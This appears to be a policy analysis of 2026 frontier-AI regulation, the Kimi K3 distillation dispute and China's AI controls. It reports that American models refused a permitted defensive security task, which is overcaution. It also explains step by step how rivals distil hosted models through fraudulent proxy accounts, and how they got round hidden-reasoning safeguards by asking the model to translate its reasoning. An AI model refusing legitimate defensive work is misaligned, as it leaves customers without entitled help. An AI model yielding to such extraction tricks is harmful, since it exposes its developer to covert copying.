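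According to Stanciuc, the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. If he is right, Commerce could repeat the June 12 order without going to court. Officials could then block a model more easily because foreigners might use it than because it might kill people, which seems backwards.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Hashim says that only Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

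### A flaw reported three days after release

Suppose a company releases a hosted model, and three days later researchers at another company tell the Commerce Department that they have made the model write working attack software. Nobody else has checked the claim.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could provisionally order the model offline on Thursday after a preliminary determination that the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the flaw first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The developer could then repair its filters and apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The developer would also have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last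 at most 37 days if the developer requested a hearing on Thursday, and at most 45 days if it did not request one. Before the provisional order ended, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting up to 90 more days, which the developer could finally challenge in court.

The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under this procedure, they could have begun and ended without a judge reviewing them, but Anthropic would have received the government's reasons and a list of what it had to do.

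Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay online while Commerce prepared a petition and the court considered it. If the flaw were as serious as the researchers claimed, attackers could use the model during that time. The process might not take long, since Cimino compares it to emergency action on workplace safety, and Mowshowitz notes that judges in such cases can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. But Commerce would have to prove its case with evidence that was only a few days old. In June, Anthropic said that weaker models could produce the same results, and a judge who heard that might well have refused a block.

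Mowshowitz argues that the government must be able to take a model down before arguing the case, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. For a hosted model, this seems right. A mistaken shutdown costs the developer revenue and inconveniences its customers, but it can be reversed. But the argument only justifies a block long enough for a judge to examine the evidence, which should not take 45 days. A law could let the Secretary act at once and have the order expire unless a court confirmed it within, say, 10 days. Such a law would be about as fast as the FRONTIER Act and would answer the concentration argument much better.

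None of the three bills seems to make developers wait for permission to release a model, so they would add little or no routine delay. The argument that restrictions would slow the US in its race with China therefore applies mainly to the blocks themselves, and to the FRONTIER Act's power to stop development. Other designs include a compulsory wait. In one reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology, Commerce's standards centre must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. The deadline limits the delay, but it also means the centre's staffing limits how good the tests can be.

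Conner's proposed override by Congress would be a limited check because the president could veto it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the original law so that long restrictions expire unless Congress votes to extend them.

Putting the power in law might also make informal pressure more effective. Officials got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 by asking, and a Secretary with a clear legal right to block models could make such requests with more force. Conner's disclosure rule would help with this only if it covered requests as well as orders.

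### The objection that any agency will be captured

A common objection to a new agency is that the companies it oversees will come to control it, or that whoever is in power will use it against opponents. Rasser replies that this "gets the problem backwards", because the current system is already open to both dangers. In June the government acted on one company's unverified claims about another company's product. He thinks Congress should ask how to design an agency that is better protected from such pressure than the current system, which has almost no protection.

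This is a good answer to people who are content with the present system, but it doesn't show that the agency would stay independent. Companies usually capture regulators slowly, by hiring their staff and supplying their technical information, and an AI agency would depend on developers for both staff and information. If a permanent agency went wrong, it could also do more damage than an improvised process, because developers and courts would be more likely to trust it.

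The bills guard against industry influence more than political influence. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers, which Commerce would license after checking their independence from the industry. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule but lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Licensing reduces that risk, but the Under Secretary, who serves under a political appointee, could revoke the licence of a verifier that gave unwelcome answers.

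A cheaper option is to improve the existing review without creating a new agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessment would add some time to the review, though the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff for it. They would protect better against industry influence than against government influence. They don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department, which has spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic, would choose which centres took part.

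### Voluntary limits

Companies could also agree to restrictions without any new law. They could promise to let outside auditors check their safeguards, which would give the public and the government better information without delaying releases. But a company that got a bad audit could still release its model unless officials used export law to block it.

Some company leaders want to go further and slow development itself. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had made commitments about this by mid-September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) includes experts' assessments of them. In October, Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether the ideas in Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development could be turned into policy language. Developers could also agree not to pass a certain level of capability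 until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. They would need a common measure of capability, and perplexity is one possibility.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. If the *N* pieces that actually came next had the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

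A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Under a limit, developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity without proving their safeguards.

However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model this way. The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s with its speed formula for supercomputers.

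Even with a better measure, somebody would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. If developers decided this together, a few executives would control the pace of AI instead of a few officials, and they could use the rules against smaller competitors. An agreement among developers would also not bind those that stayed out, including Chinese ones. Limits on capability would delay development, so the argument from the US-China race applies more strongly to them than to any of the bills, except where the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary halt development.

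## Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the market, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls it the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot conceded that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall, but K3 beat both in a ranking of how well models program the visible parts of websites. On July 17, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone, but Mowshowitz and others thought K3 was still several months behind.

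David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, blamed American rules. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

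Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had a different explanation. On July 22 he accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. If he was right, K3 was good partly because a Chinese company could use an American model, which is a reason to tighten access. Two of President Trump's advisers therefore drew opposite conclusions from K3 within a week.

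### How distillation works

Distillation needs a stronger model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. A company that can reach the teacher only through hosted access would do roughly this:

1. It writes a huge number of prompts about the skills it wants, such as programming, or takes real prompts from its own users.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as what the result is.
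3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers piece by piece, adjusting its weights so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. This lowers the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question and learns from the ones the teacher grades highest. DeepSeek used Claude for grading, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

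Distillation does not require the teacher model's weights. In its original form, the student model is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next piece of text. Hosted services usually do not reveal those probabilities, but training on the text alone works well enough, and any paying user can get the text. A ban on exporting weights therefore does nothing to prevent distillation.

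The amount of text needed is also fairly small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it at around 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, for distilling DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI also gives scores for students of different sizes that learned from R1:

| Model | Weights in use (billions) | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | Graduate-level science |
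|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student is still good at the easier maths, but on the science questions it scores only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts and at tasks unlike the ones they trained on. A model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many kinds of situations.

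Abilities that the teacher's filters block should transfer badly too, because they rarely appear in its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason K3 was much worse than the leading American models at writing software attacks in tests by the British and American governments. Moonshot might also have left such material out of its training data. The filters themselves don't transfer, and K3 helped the testers with attacks without refusing. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that barely mention those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning.

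### The evidence against Moonshot

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. The June figures, from a letter to US senators, appear in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
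| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 (for April to June) | nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 (for May to July) | over 151 million |

The three companies in the February report together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's seem to have been, Moonshot got about 26 billion tokens, several times the number needed to distil R1. Alibaba's two periods overlap, so either its use of Claude rose enormously in July or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

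Anthropic says it identified Moonshot from technical details of the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September it added that Moonshot had secretly answered some of its users' requests with Claude instead of Kimi and saved the exchanges for training. It also said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed Claude their users' conversations, some of which contained names, email addresses and company data.

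Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without its account records. OpenAI has also complained. According to an essay in Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. The essay says such collection partly explains China's apparent efficiency.

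The reports are good evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude at some point, but weaker evidence that it distilled Fable to make K3. The February report came out long before Fable, and the September report says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. According to CyberScoop, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, but several AI experts objected that he had not justified the accusation.

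K3's behaviour provides some more evidence. One user whom Mowshowitz cites found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning followed Claude's patterns. This suggests that K3's training data included a good deal of Claude's text, but it does not show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it. Some of it could have come from the public web.

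Even people who are sure that Moonshot distilled Claude disagree about how much it helped. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, guessed that distillation accounted for about 15 percent of K3's unusually large gains on benchmarks, and that more of this came from Claude's grading than from direct imitation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying he did not think K3's performance could "be explained away by distillation". OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation, so Ball had little reason to play it down. Moonshot credits design changes and better data with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and K3 is also a very large model. Most plausibly, distillation helped K3 but was not the main reason for its quality.

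### The threat of sanctions and the Chinese reply

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who replied that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. That is a fair objection to the word "theft", though opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud regardless of copyright. Kratsios himself praised "legitimate" distillation for producing smaller and more efficient models. American developers routinely use the same method on their own models for this purpose, so the dispute is about permission and deception.

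US officials said they would investigate Chinese companies and might impose sanctions. They could already use the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. A panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but by mid-June the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

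Some officials also wanted to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report about an earlier plan to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped that plan, but K3 revived such efforts. Banning K3 would have deprived Moonshot of some American customers and American startups of a capable model, without undoing any distillation. By July 24 the administration was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this position could support action against particular companies. The November rule on rented chips, however, covers Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything.

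China's government first responded directly on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing, and called them hegemonic behaviour. It pointed to the very short time between the releases of the American and Chinese models. It also called the accusation a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Nearly 200 American startups, it said, had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry warned that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests, but also asked for more dialogue on AI.

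The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model, and it did not address the fraudulent accounts, the most specific part of the American case. When Anthropic published further accusations in September, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported the ministry's position that the charge of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law.

### Could rules made in June affect a model released in July?

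Both American explanations depend on timing. Sacks complains about reviews before release, but the rules requiring them were at most about six weeks old when K3 appeared. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, and a model of its size takes months to plan and train, so the June rules came too late to help Moonshot build it.

They also did little to make the American models look worse. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were back or newly on sale when K3 appeared, so the earlier delays no longer mattered to customers choosing among them. Sacks made a stronger point when he cited reports that K3 had completed a defensive security task that both American models refused. Overcautious filters can send customers to a Chinese competitor, though this means losing business, not technical progress. His warning about data centres could also prove right, since a shortage would directly limit training,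 but the effect would take years to appear.

If the June measures affected K3 at all, they probably made it slightly worse, because Moonshot could not distil Fable or GPT-5.6 while the public had no access to them.

Moonshot's defenders used the timing to deny the distillation of Fable altogether. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", counting from Fable's return on July 1. But Fable had first been available from June 9 to June 12, and distillation can come at the end of training, after the slow and expensive part. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses about 50 billion weights at a time, so training it on 4 billion tokens would take:

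6 × (50 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 operations

The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 could do this in about 25 minutes at 40 percent of their rated speed, or in less than a day if the real process were fifty times slower. Collecting the text would not have been a serious obstacle either. Alibaba's accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude per day at the peak of its campaign, so an effort on that scale could have gathered almost 9 million in Fable's first three days.

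Xian's argument shows that Moonshot cannot have built most of K3 by distilling Fable. It does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable for some late improvements, or that it had used older Claude models for months.

### Can distillation make up for scarce compute?

In April, before K3's release, Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. That gap is realistic for Chinese companies, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai) combined. Developers with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models. But each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

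Better researchers are unlikely to be enough. A shortage of chips may push a company to try risky, efficient ideas, but testing them also takes compute. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying methods helps somewhat more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that copies a method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leaders keep improving theirs. The leaders can also copy methods from their competitors, especially those that publish their weights.

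Epoch AI found distillation the most promising of these routes. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI called the evidence patchy and guessed that distillation can make a developer's compute several times as effective. If it made each chip four times as useful, for example, a tenfold gap in compute would in effect shrink to two and a half times. That would let a company follow the leaders fairly closely but probably not overtake them. Epoch AI therefore did not expect the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow much over the next two or three years, and was less sure about the period after that.

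On this analysis, K3 is weak evidence that chip controls have failed. Anthropic argues that people mistake Chinese progress for evidence of failure because they don't see how much of it depends on American models. The argument is convenient for Anthropic. It is also awkward for supporters of chip controls, because restricting chips without policing access to models achieves less if a company can recover much of its disadvantage by sending questions to Claude. Moonshot may also have had better chips than the controls allow. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports an official's claim that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for K3, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

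### What limits on access could achieve

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The companies it accuses gained access through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards and resell the access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

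Stricter identity checks would make new accounts more expensive, but some proxies use login details stolen from real companies, whose accounts would already have passed the checks. A cap on use would restrict honest customers too. At Alibaba's peak, its roughly 3,500 accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day each, which a programmer running automated coding agents could plausibly reach. A cap of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba to find 30,000 accounts instead, but it would also have made the service nearly useless to many honest programmers.

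Nationality rules would add very little. Someone who pays with a stolen card will also lie about being American, so the rules would mostly exclude honest foreigners. The June order did stop Moonshot from using Fable, but only because Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone. A law punishing proxy services could be more useful, at least against those within reach of American courts.

Keeping a model from the public works better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. But the protection ends when the model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's therefore delays distillation by about 13 days, and ordinary customers have to wait too. To hold a rival back by six months,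 a developer would have to give up six months of public sales or find enough trusted customers to pay for the model.

Developers can also make the answers less useful for training, mainly by hiding the model's full reasoning. Distillers have tried to get round this by telling Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company tested over 12,000 requests to find out which tricks worked. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

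These defences seem to be having some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only one source, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame outsiders. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says that a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Still, the delay is better evidence of slower development than anything that resulted from the June export order, and the safeguards behind it came from the American developers themselves.

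## China's controls on its own AI models

Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator before offering a model to the public. In 2026 their government also began to restrict what technology they can send abroad, which foreigners can buy their companies and where their researchers can travel. These controls contradict the race argument's assumption that Chinese developers face no burden comparable to the limits on American ones.

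### Rules for releasing a model in China

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the Interim Measures, which took effect on August 15, 2023. *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes them as China's first legislation specifically on generative AI. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, produce text that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies must also assess the safety of any service that could influence public opinion and register it with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every chatbot.

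A 2024 technical standard sets the tests and passing scores for the assessment. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. Reviewers check at least 4,000 pieces of the training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

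Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial law, while the American review measures how well a model can attack computers. A model could therefore easily pass one country's review and fail the other's.

China's exam delays the release of models but does not limit training, and the Interim Measures exempt models that a company never offers to the Chinese public. It is less clear how the measures apply to open weights, because a file that people download is not obviously a service. But a company that builds a public product on another developer's model is supposed to choose a registered model, so developers that want Chinese business customers have a good reason to register theirs.

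The authorities can also investigate a developer after release. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report from September that China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, as Anthropic had alleged.

### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met leading AI companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. The main account is a Reuters report, printed as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It relies on three unnamed people, who did not all confirm every part:

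- All three said that the talks took place and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part.
- Two said that the limits under discussion covered open models as well as closed ones, and that they might apply only to future models.
- One said that officials talked about making any leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law.
- The same person said that officials raised the possibility of restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

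The consultations were still going on in late July, according to a separate Financial Times report cited in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

The best-known version of the proposed limits has three tiers. Chinese legal experts suggested it at a roundtable in May, not in these talks, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be kept unreleased or limited to domestic use. Reuters presented the scheme as a hint of what officials might do, but no source has said the ministry adopted it.

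Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. Officials had also recently seen technology leave the country when Manus, a start-up that made an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to cancel the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

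### The October draft

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The banned technologies would include AI that writes and alters malicious code, and models trained on what the state classes as core national data. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence.

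So would the core technology of the most capable general models. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model falls under the draft if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first test uses the same number as the American rule of January 2025 and would probably catch few Chinese models for now. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the top Chinese model of 2025 by training compute, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Even the much larger Kimi K3 uses only about 50 billion weights at a time. At six operations per token for each weight in use, Moonshot could have reached the threshold only by training it on:

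10^26 / (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

That is about nine times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The size test covers more models, including K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. But it is crude because it counts weights that are unused most of the time.

The ranking test's threshold rises automatically as frontier models improve, whereas the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s rose only when officials revised them. But different rankings give different results, and a developer can't be sure of its model's rank until after the release.

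The exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The Commerce Ministry (2026) said in a statement published with the draft that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A developer that wanted to publish a restricted model's weights would get an automatic licence, which is granted more or less on request. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need a licence to install such a model on a foreign customer's servers, though the ministry might grant one automatically if the company used its own cloud abroad.

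This is nearly the reverse of the June order against Anthropic, which restricted hosted access, and it is closer to the usual meaning of an export. It also gives up little control, because Beijing could still later order a company to cut off its foreign users.

The ministry cited safety as a reason, saying it wanted to keep AI under human control and malicious code away from non-state groups and other malicious actors. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who stress the loss of core technology to foreigners, so the Chinese case for controls mixes the two reasons, as the US case does.

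The October announcement immediately required companies to register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner. The public could comment on the rest of the announcement until November 15, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Limits on travel and investment

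Wu (2026), in *愈管愈寬！*, cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Its unnamed sources said the restriction was not a complete ban and that Beijing planned to extend it to more people over time.

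Since September 15, a published rule has also allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security (Huang, 2026, in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？*). The rule gives a legal basis for stopping particular people but does not mention approval for whole families.

In June, the Chinese government issued rules that tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. After the Manus sale, Beijing also acted to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

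| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment and registration of public AI services | In force since August 2023 |
| Control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| Exit bans to protect technological security | In force since September 15, 2026 |
| Registration before listed technology goes abroad | In force since October 16, 2026 |
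| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Published draft |
| Travel approval for AI staff and some families | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Treating AI leaks as national security offences | Raised in the talks, according to one unnamed source |
| Limits on who can fund AI start-ups | Raised in the talks, according to one unnamed source |
| No public release of the most sensitive models | Suggested by legal experts |

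### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Officially, China still favours openness. President Xi Jinping publicly supported open source in July, the same month the talks became public. In a statement on distillation that month, translated by CSET, the Commerce Ministry said that Chinese companies gave equal weight to self-reliance and open cooperation.

The companies also have commercial reasons to give their weights away. Luong describes a loop in which free weights attract users, who adapt and improve the models, and the improved models attract more users. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the website Hugging Face. Giving weights away also costs less in China than it would in America, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

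A shortage of chips is another reason. Four large American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by the estimate Luong uses, or up to $98 billion by another. A developer with few chips cannot serve many foreign customers, but they can run the model themselves if it publishes the weights. A Chinese academic article, *从代码开源到权重开放*, adds that open weights make it faster to adapt models to Chinese chips.

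Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has adopted it out of necessity. If the shortage of chips is the main reason, companies may publish less once they can serve more customers themselves, but they have reason to continue if the main aim is to set the world's technical standards.

### Will the best Chinese models stay downloadable?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), two weeks before the October draft, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

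The July talks support him, since officials discussed limits on open models as well as closed ones. The draft's treatment of cyber abilities also supports him. A government that wants to require a licence for AI that finds software flaws will be uneasy about the publication of a general model that does this well, because criminals could use the model against Chinese hospitals and banks too. Even with an automatic licence, the ministry learns who is about to publish what, and officials could make the licence less automatic without designing a new system.

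The strongest evidence against Fedasiuk is that the ministry could have restricted open weights in October but chose to make them easy to publish. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The account's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because registration is only a notification and the account had an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

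Chinese companies therefore seem unlikely to stop publishing most of their models in the near future. A narrower version of Fedasiuk's prediction is quite plausible, in which they keep publishing most models but hold back the first one with abilities like those of Mythos. The ministry could probably bring this about with a phone call, without any change in Chinese law.

### What closure would mean for the American arguments

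Opponents of American limits often say that the limits drive users to open Chinese models. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Fortune (2026) that the June order against Anthropic was "a great move for China". Open models appeal to users partly because nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded. If China offered its best models only through hosted access, a hospital in Brazil would have to trust either Washington or Beijing not to cut it off, and the American shutdown would be a weaker reason to choose a Chinese model. Chinese hosted models would still be cheap, however, and the hospital could keep any older weights it had.

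China's existing controls weaken the claim that only American developers face restraints, although nobody has measured how much those controls slow Chinese research. Export licences affect sales more than training. The travel limits could do more damage, because ambitious researchers may leave China early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission to leave. Limits on foreign funding would hurt companies that already have much less to spend than their American rivals.

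If China closed its models, the effects would be mixed for supporters of the advantage argument. American developers would lose a free source of ideas. DeepSeek's R1, for example, popularised very large models that activate only a small share of their weights, a design that is now standard. The American lead would also be harder to measure, because models that Chinese officials keep secret would not appear in public rankings. But Chinese developers would find it harder to learn from each other.

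Closing Chinese models would make the world somewhat safer from misuse, because the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model and the American review cannot. It might also make agreements between the US and China easier, because a government can promise to hold back a dangerous model only if it can stop its own companies from releasing it. The two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI in September, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

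The concentration argument would become stronger, because officials in both countries would then control access to the most advanced AI. The Chinese government has done better than the American one on one of the argument's tests, since it published numerical thresholds and asked for comments while the White House kept its framework secret. But Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win, while a Chinese developer would have little hope of doing the same against its own government. The developer's executives may even need government permission to travel, including for family holidays.

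People in countries without a frontier developer would lose the most. But China's Commerce Ministry has promised easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

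## What the measurements show about restrictions and the pace of AI

The advantage argument and the race-cost argument both depend on how far the United States leads China and on whether restrictions change that lead. Estimates of the capability gap published in 2026 range from about one to eight months. Some compare American models with Chinese ones, and others compare closed models with open-weight ones. This difference matters less than it might seem, because as of 2026 most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

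### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and counted the months since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, before any of the 2026 measures.

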